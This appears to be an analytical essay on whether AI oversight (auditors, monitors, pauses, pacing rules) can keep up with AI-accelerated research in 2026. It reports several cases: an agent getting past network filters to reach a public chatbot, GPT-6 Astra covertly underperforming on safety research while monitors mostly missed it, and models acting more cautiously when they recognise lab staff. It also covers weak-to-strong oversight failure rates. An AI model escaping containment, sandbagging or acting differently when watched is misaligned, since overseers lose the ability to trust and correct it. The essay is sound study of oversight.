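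The second pause followed a September 20 incident. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that the gap was closed and to attack the system again to look for others. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

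This pause happened because OpenAI lacked evidence that its containment worked, not because too few people were watching the agents. Its safety argument had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet, and the incident showed that it could. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper account, reports that an automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. It adds that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running, and that OpenAI would start a new run instead of resuming the stopped one. At least some of that run's work was therefore lost, on top of the 11 days.

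More checking during those 11 days would have been worth a lot to OpenAI. If half of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 went to research, as in 2025, its research chips cost about $68 million a day. Some of those chips were probably still in use for smaller models, but a team that could have completed the security tests a day earlier might have saved the company tens of millions of dollars.

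Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. Under that rule, evidence of safety would be a required input to training, much as phosphorus is to a plant. But OpenAI would be setting the rule for itself and could change it, so the comparison holds only while the rule stays in place.

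Governments can impose requirements on AI developers. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. An executive order that month also set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that it does so in practice.

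These holds are harder to interpret than OpenAI's. As of early November, The Information reported, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell what a model had to pass. Thirty days is also a maximum for access, and a government test that runs alongside a company's own testing may add no delay. The June order shows that a government can take a finished model off the market in a day, but not whether officials had too few people to test it.

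### Are there enough auditors?

On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) gives January 31 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The hiring requirement would delay a model only if its training or release had to wait for the audit.

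Other governments want the same AI evaluators. California has been especially keen to rely on them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). METR already had too few staff to test every leading model.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands. AI companies want to hire most of the people with this expertise.

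The number of specialists required may still be modest. If each of the six companies trains four frontier models a year, and each model needs assessing when training starts, when staff begin to use it, and before release, that makes 72 assessments a year. If each assessment takes a team of 20 specialists six weeks, nine teams, or 180 people, could do them all. Companies that spend billions on compute could easily pay their salaries, but it is much harder to find 180 people who know how frontier models are built and don't depend on the companies that build them.

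More people would not solve every problem. Chiodo says that auditors who have a million documents but no access to staff can get nothing done. Yet auditors who work alongside staff may come to see them as friends, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls that arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Krywko also notes that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, so it is hard to say whether any auditor has done enough.

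Besides outgrowing tests, models can behave differently depending on who is using them, which complicates evaluation. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognized the person. An auditor who sees only the more cautious behavior could approve a model that treats ordinary users differently.

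There are probably too few qualified auditors to check every frontier model deeply and independently, although the evidence for this is mostly the judgement of a few practitioners. Meeting the December deadline is much easier, since a company can do so by signing a contract. The contract would add oversight capacity, but the oversight achieved would depend on what the auditors get to see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

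### Should developers slow down until safeguards catch up?

If reviewers are hard to find, the other way to raise the share of work that gets checked is to produce less. In Gan's formula, cutting the volume from 200 items to 100 raises the share from 40% back to 60% without adding reviewers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has become the most prominent advocate of deliberate slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for a law. He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely.

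Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes the proposed law. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. Government testers or licensed third parties could block a release or a training run. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless the model's safety and security had improved to match. Developers would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, gives the wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days.

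Such a law would make checking a condition of going further for the whole industry, as OpenAI's framework did for Astra. Companies would then have a commercial reason to invest in checking.

Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these rules on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve security and the model's alignment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, about 3% of its workforce. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep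 up.

Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If AI systems' time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival that kept training would lengthen its systems' horizons by about 30% in six weeks. Investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

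Naito's distinction between the size of a load and its growth rate helps in judging these measures. A single six-week delay pushes everything back six weeks but leaves the growth rate unchanged. A waiting period for every new model could slow the growth. If a developer produces a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, a 60-day wait by up to a third, and a 90-day wait by up to a half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait.

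OpenAI's leaders have moved in a similar direction. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that the industry had settled on the mild word "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development of new models.

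Some critics object to who would control a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race. The concern also applies to the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to work with, who can publish their findings, although Anthropic keeps the right to remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei says the company can't remove a finding for being unfavorable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any such right has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

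Karpf's objection applies most clearly to the voluntary steps, which Anthropic can end at any time. It is weaker against a law that would let outsiders block a training run, but such a law would need auditors, who are already scarce.

Other critics want more than a delay. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Several safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the rest of the industry towards that practice. A 14-day wait does little to address these objections, since Anthropic can use the model to develop its successor once the wait ends.

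The September plan also faces opposition from the other side. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented from it and that Washington called it a hoax. Competition with China is the most serious obstacle to longer waits. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Two 90-day waits would use up about six months of that lead if each delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers did not slow down as well. Amodei therefore pairs his plan with export controls on chips and an attempt to coordinate with China on safety.

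## Do the law's conditions hold when AI helps to make its own inputs?

The law of the minimum is safe to use only in a steady state, with everything else equal and the interaction between inputs under control. Frontier AI breaks all three conditions to some degree. AI models now write code for their successors, produce training data for them and check other models' work, so what a company makes this month becomes an input next month. How much this matters depends mainly on how long a diagnosis of the scarce input has to stay true.

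### How fast is the process changing?

No real system is perfectly steady, but a bottle experiment at sea works because little else changes in 48 hours. A careful measurement of what limits an AI company this week may likewise still be right next week but useless for planning a data centre that opens in 2028.

The best evidence of the pace of change is METR's review of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), using interviews and internal data on benchmarks and training. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

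METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting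 change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

The redactions make it harder to identify a limiting input than the error bars do. The material Anthropic removed includes details of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts, so readers cannot check METR's statement that it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

Epoch AI also found strong evidence that progress across the industry has sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures of AI capability it tested. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. This suggests that a change of method explains part of the acceleration.

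OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents complete, without help, the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. People therefore had to finish or redo 77 of every 100 such tasks in March and 54 in October. If researchers' time was the limiting input and nothing else changed, the same staff could get through about 40% more of these tasks. The real gain is uncertain because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may have chosen different kinds in October.

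The average also hides large differences between research tasks. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A shortage of staff could therefore ease in one team and persist in another.

Anthropic's figures show an even faster change. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and messages, sorted them into categories, and had Claude study how staff carried out each kind. A separate Claude model then graded the level of automation. Grading errors could change the 26% figure considerably, but only enormous errors could obscure a rise this large.

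All this reduces the human work needed for each unit of progress, so an earlier diagnosis of the limiting input may no longer hold.

Outsiders also learn of such changes late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If AI systems' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they had roughly doubled by the time METR published the review on November 5.

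### Did AI researchers or extra chips cause the acceleration?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It thinks other factors contributed to the gains of late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how productive researchers would have to be for AI capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the review or see the redacted evidence. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

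Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, research labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra guesses that today it would take about ten times the labour.

Staff estimates in informal Slack polls ran as high as 12 times, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. Kwa's lower estimate of about 2.5 times covers only help with coding and rests on code figures from the second quarter.

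Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably didn't leave its research compute on the old path. If AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment they run is worth more, and the company has a reason to pay for more of them. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

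For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to grow 5.3-fold if research compute stayed the same, but only 2.5-fold if compute grew in step with it. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

Outsiders cannot verify whether Anthropic's research compute grew that way. Even if it did, one could argue that AI caused the extra spending by making experiments more valuable. That dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a rule restricting research compute would slow AI research more if much of the speed-up comes through experiments.

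In the same model, automating one input can make another scarcer. If AI multiplies research labour by five and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2.4 times as fast. An extra chip then adds 2.4 times as much to progress as it did before, while an extra unit of labour adds about half as much. A lab that once wanted more researchers might now want more chips, simply because it automated research. The shift would be stronger with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

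### Everything else doesn't stay equal

When AI agents do part of a company's research, the company can't easily test the effect of extra compute while holding labour fixed, because the agents and the experiments run on the same chips. An agent that designs an experiment uses compute that could have run one. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

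The 6% doesn't measure how hard Anthropic works on safety. The company says safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of people or money could be higher. A single week may also be unusual. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

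Companies can change such a split quickly. An engineer can stop one job and start another on the same chips within hours, although not every chip is available for every use. But a data centre takes years to plan and build, and becoming a good reviewer of frontier research takes years of practice.

Some people want to use this flexibility to slow AI development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and therefore as a possible lever. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to verify how companies use their compute. Each company would log every job on its chips, and people and AI would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps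 every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

Dean and Larsen describe an imaginary company that devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities and 19% to serving customers. With pacing, it would devote 20% to capabilities and 51% to serving customers. The effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that compute has the 45% weight it has in Greenblatt's model and that research labour stays the same.

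| Elasticity between compute and labour | Fall in the pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's main estimate) | 35% |

The cut slows research considerably at every elasticity in the table, so governments wouldn't need to settle the dispute over substitution before using it. The true effect could be larger, because the cut would also remove some of the AI labour. Dean and Larsen count the compute that agents use for capabilities research as part of the capabilities share.

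However, if total compute keeps growing, a cap on research's share only delays research. For a company that quadruples its compute every year, 20% of the total would equal the old 66% after about ten months. The extra compute for customers would also bring in revenue to help pay for more chips. Unless the rules also limit total compute, a cap could therefore slow research this year but leave the company with more compute in three years than it would otherwise have had.

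Dean and Larsen's method is also vulnerable to cheating. A company could rent chips from someone else and leave them out of the log, or mislabel capabilities work. Dean and Larsen say that the basic version of their method could not withstand such cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. IFP, a think tank in Washington, has a more conditional plan, in which governments would encourage companies to move chips and staff towards safety research or towards spreading the benefits of existing models if automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

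### The limit depends on the deadline

Some inputs can change faster than others, so which input limits a company depends on how long the company has to adjust. Suppose a company can count research as output only once somebody has checked it. The figures below are in projects a month.

| Time to adjust | What changes | Chips could support | Checkers could support | Limiting input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
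| None | Nothing | 30 | 40 | Chips |
| One week | The company moves chips from customers to research | 50 | 40 | Checkers |
| Six months | It hires and trains contractors to check | 50 | 60 | Chips |
| Three years | A new data centre opens and some contractors become experts | 120 | 80 | Checkers |

A survey of researchers on the first day would find that they all wanted chips. If a manager responded by ordering a data centre, the chips would arrive after checking had become the limit, and the company could have fixed the chip shortage in a week. The order of the last column depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows why evidence about what is scarce in one period can't settle what is scarce in another. Gorban's result that adaptation evens out shortages applies only to the extent that managers have had time to adapt.

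The time needed also depends on who is adjusting. A leading lab can still outbid other users for existing chips, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, but the industry as a whole has to wait for factories to make more.

### When a program can replace a reader

The third condition is that the supply of one input doesn't affect the supply of another. The condition fails whenever a company uses chips to check AI work, because more chips then allow more checking. If AI checkers were perfect substitutes for human reviewers, a company could make up for a shortage of reviewers by adding compute.

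Mathematics comes closest. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the new version in 24 days. At two pages an hour, a mathematician would need 7,500 hours, nearly four working years, to read the original once. The project also found mostly minor errors in the published arguments that human readers had missed or left uncorrected.

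Machine-checked proof works so well because the final checker is a proof assistant rather than a language model. The proof assistant doesn't have the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof, and a plausible explanation doesn't affect its result. A proof ten times as long needs more compute but hardly any more human time, because people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should.

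Few other products have a specification this exact. A program can confirm that software passes its tests, but somebody has to decide whether those tests cover what matters. Somebody also has to judge whether an experiment that ran without errors tested the right question. Companies use AI models to make these judgments, but the model that checks the work can fail for the same reasons as the model that produced it.

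### How far can AI monitors replace people?

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how much human work AI already replaces. IT之家 describes two systems. One checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The other reads transcripts of what agents have done and flags about 100,000 a week for further examination, of which people review about 50.

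People read roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. No company could hire enough staff to read all billion decisions, and without the monitors most of this activity would go unchecked. In the checked-share formula, the monitors raise the machines' share almost to 1. But the formula counts an item as checked even if the checker is poor, and the quality of the checking here depends almost entirely on how well a model chooses the 50 transcripts that people see.

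People could test the monitors by reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitors passed, but rarer problems take more reading to rule out. If reviewers read 50 random transcripts and found nothing wrong, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 6%. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would have to read about 3,000 without finding a problem.

Adding more AI checkers helps only with errors that the checkers can detect. Suppose AI workers make 1,000 errors, and the checker misses 300 of them because it shares the workers' blind spot. It has an 80% chance of catching each of the other 700. On average, one check leaves 440 errors and two independent checks leave 328. Any number of further checks leaves at least 300. A human reviewer who caught half of those 300 would then catch more errors than a thousand extra copies of the checker.

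Using a model from a different company as the checker should help, but perhaps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the result suggests that AI checkers may make the same mistakes as the models they check, but it doesn't estimate how many bugs they miss.

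Oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between maker and checker grows. Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured this by treating oversight as a game in which a weaker model tries to catch a stronger one that is trying to deceive it, for example by hiding a malicious flaw in code. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system chess players use, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about 91% of the points.

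They then considered a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which, if it passes, checks the next. Short steps are safer individually, but there are more of them to get wrong. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. With a total gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final model, the estimated chance of successful oversight was:

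| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate between models | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further as the final model grew stronger. These rates describe a hard case, because the stronger model is always an opponent, and real companies can also restrict what a model is allowed to do or inspect its internals. The variation between games may be the more useful finding, because how far compute can replace human overseers depends on the task. A company can improve its chances of overseeing a model successfully by choosing tasks and forms of checking that favour the overseer.

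*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Such underperformance is hard for a monitor to detect because there may be no forbidden action to flag, and a poor result can look like an honest failure on a difficult problem.

This failure affects two inputs together, because companies want AI models to help with safety research partly to build better monitors. If a model does that research badly and the existing monitors don't notice, using more compute for the research may add less oversight than the company believes. The finding doesn't show that AI checkers are useless. But OpenAI's staff discovered the problem after first noticing something wrong in the model's work themselves, which is a reason to keep people who can tell good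 research from bad.

### Do agents wear out their overseers?

That skill may itself be an input that AI companies are using up. In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that heavy use of agents erodes the skills of the people who oversee them. If they are right, producing more AI work reduces the supply of people able to check it. The barrel has no equivalent interaction, because filling it doesn't shorten a stave.

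There is some evidence for two ways this could happen. The first is that people may never learn the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average, against 67% for the rest. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is a large part of an overseer's job.

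People may also lose a skill they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison was not randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall.

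Hiring could make a shortage of reviewers worse, because junior engineers are the obvious candidates to become senior ones later. Wilmers and colleagues found that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and that juniors' share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement when they hire, and less on technical expertise in a particular field.

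Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares, and the company tripled in size. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce. On those numbers, Anthropic would have about 1.8 times as many junior technical employees as before. It hasn't stopped training people, although each junior now has more senior colleagues and far more AI output around them.

Anthropic can also recruit people who learned elsewhere, as long as other companies keep training beginners. If every software company cut its junior hiring, the supply of experienced reviewers would shrink for all of them, though it would take years to show. A fall in junior hiring at one fast-growing company is weak evidence that this is happening, and AI isn't the only possible cause.

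There are better reasons for optimism. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked the AI to explain the ideas tended to learn more than those who simply had it write the code, so how people use an assistant matters as well as how much they use it. People can also practise reviewing directly, and agents produce plenty of examples. A company could plant errors in its code and score reviewers on how many they find, or have them do some work by hand, as airlines have pilots do some flying by hand.

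A more radical reply is that overseers won't need the old skills. Few programmers can read the machine code their compilers produce, and hardly anyone considers this a crisis of oversight. But a compiler follows fixed rules, translates the same program the same way each time, and makes errors rarely enough that engineers can track them down individually. Current agents offer nothing like that assurance. The argument is strong for work that a proof assistant can check, and much weaker for deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

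Skill also affects whether people check at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The company gains more from a success, and loses more from a failure, than the worker does.

The table applies their figures to two workers who differ only in how easily they find an AI's mistakes. They are equally good at the task, and doing it by hand takes each of them two units of effort.

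| Worker | What the worker chooses | Tasks done correctly | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one, without AI | Do it by hand | 75% | 6.9 |
| Poor checker, with AI | Hand it over and don't check | 65% | 4.9 |
| Good checker, with AI | Hand it over and check | 80% | 8.6 |

For a worker who is poor at checking, checking AI's work takes more effort than it's worth to them, but handing over the task is still better than doing it by hand. The worker therefore skips checking, but not out of laziness or overconfidence. The company loses because it bears most of the cost of the extra mistakes. In this model, AI makes good checkers more valuable than before and poor ones less valuable.

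A better AI can even make results worse. Suppose a poor checker works faster, so that doing the task by hand takes only one unit of effort. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker prefers to do the task. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker prefers to hand the task over, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues assume each worker's skill is fixed. If Mitchell and colleagues are right that using agents erodes it, a good checker could gradually become a poor one, and would then have a reason to stop checking. Companies can encourage checking by making it easier or by giving workers a larger stake in the result. Huang and colleagues warn that changing workers' incentives can backfire, so a company would need to measure how many errors its reviewers catch as well as how much work they approve.
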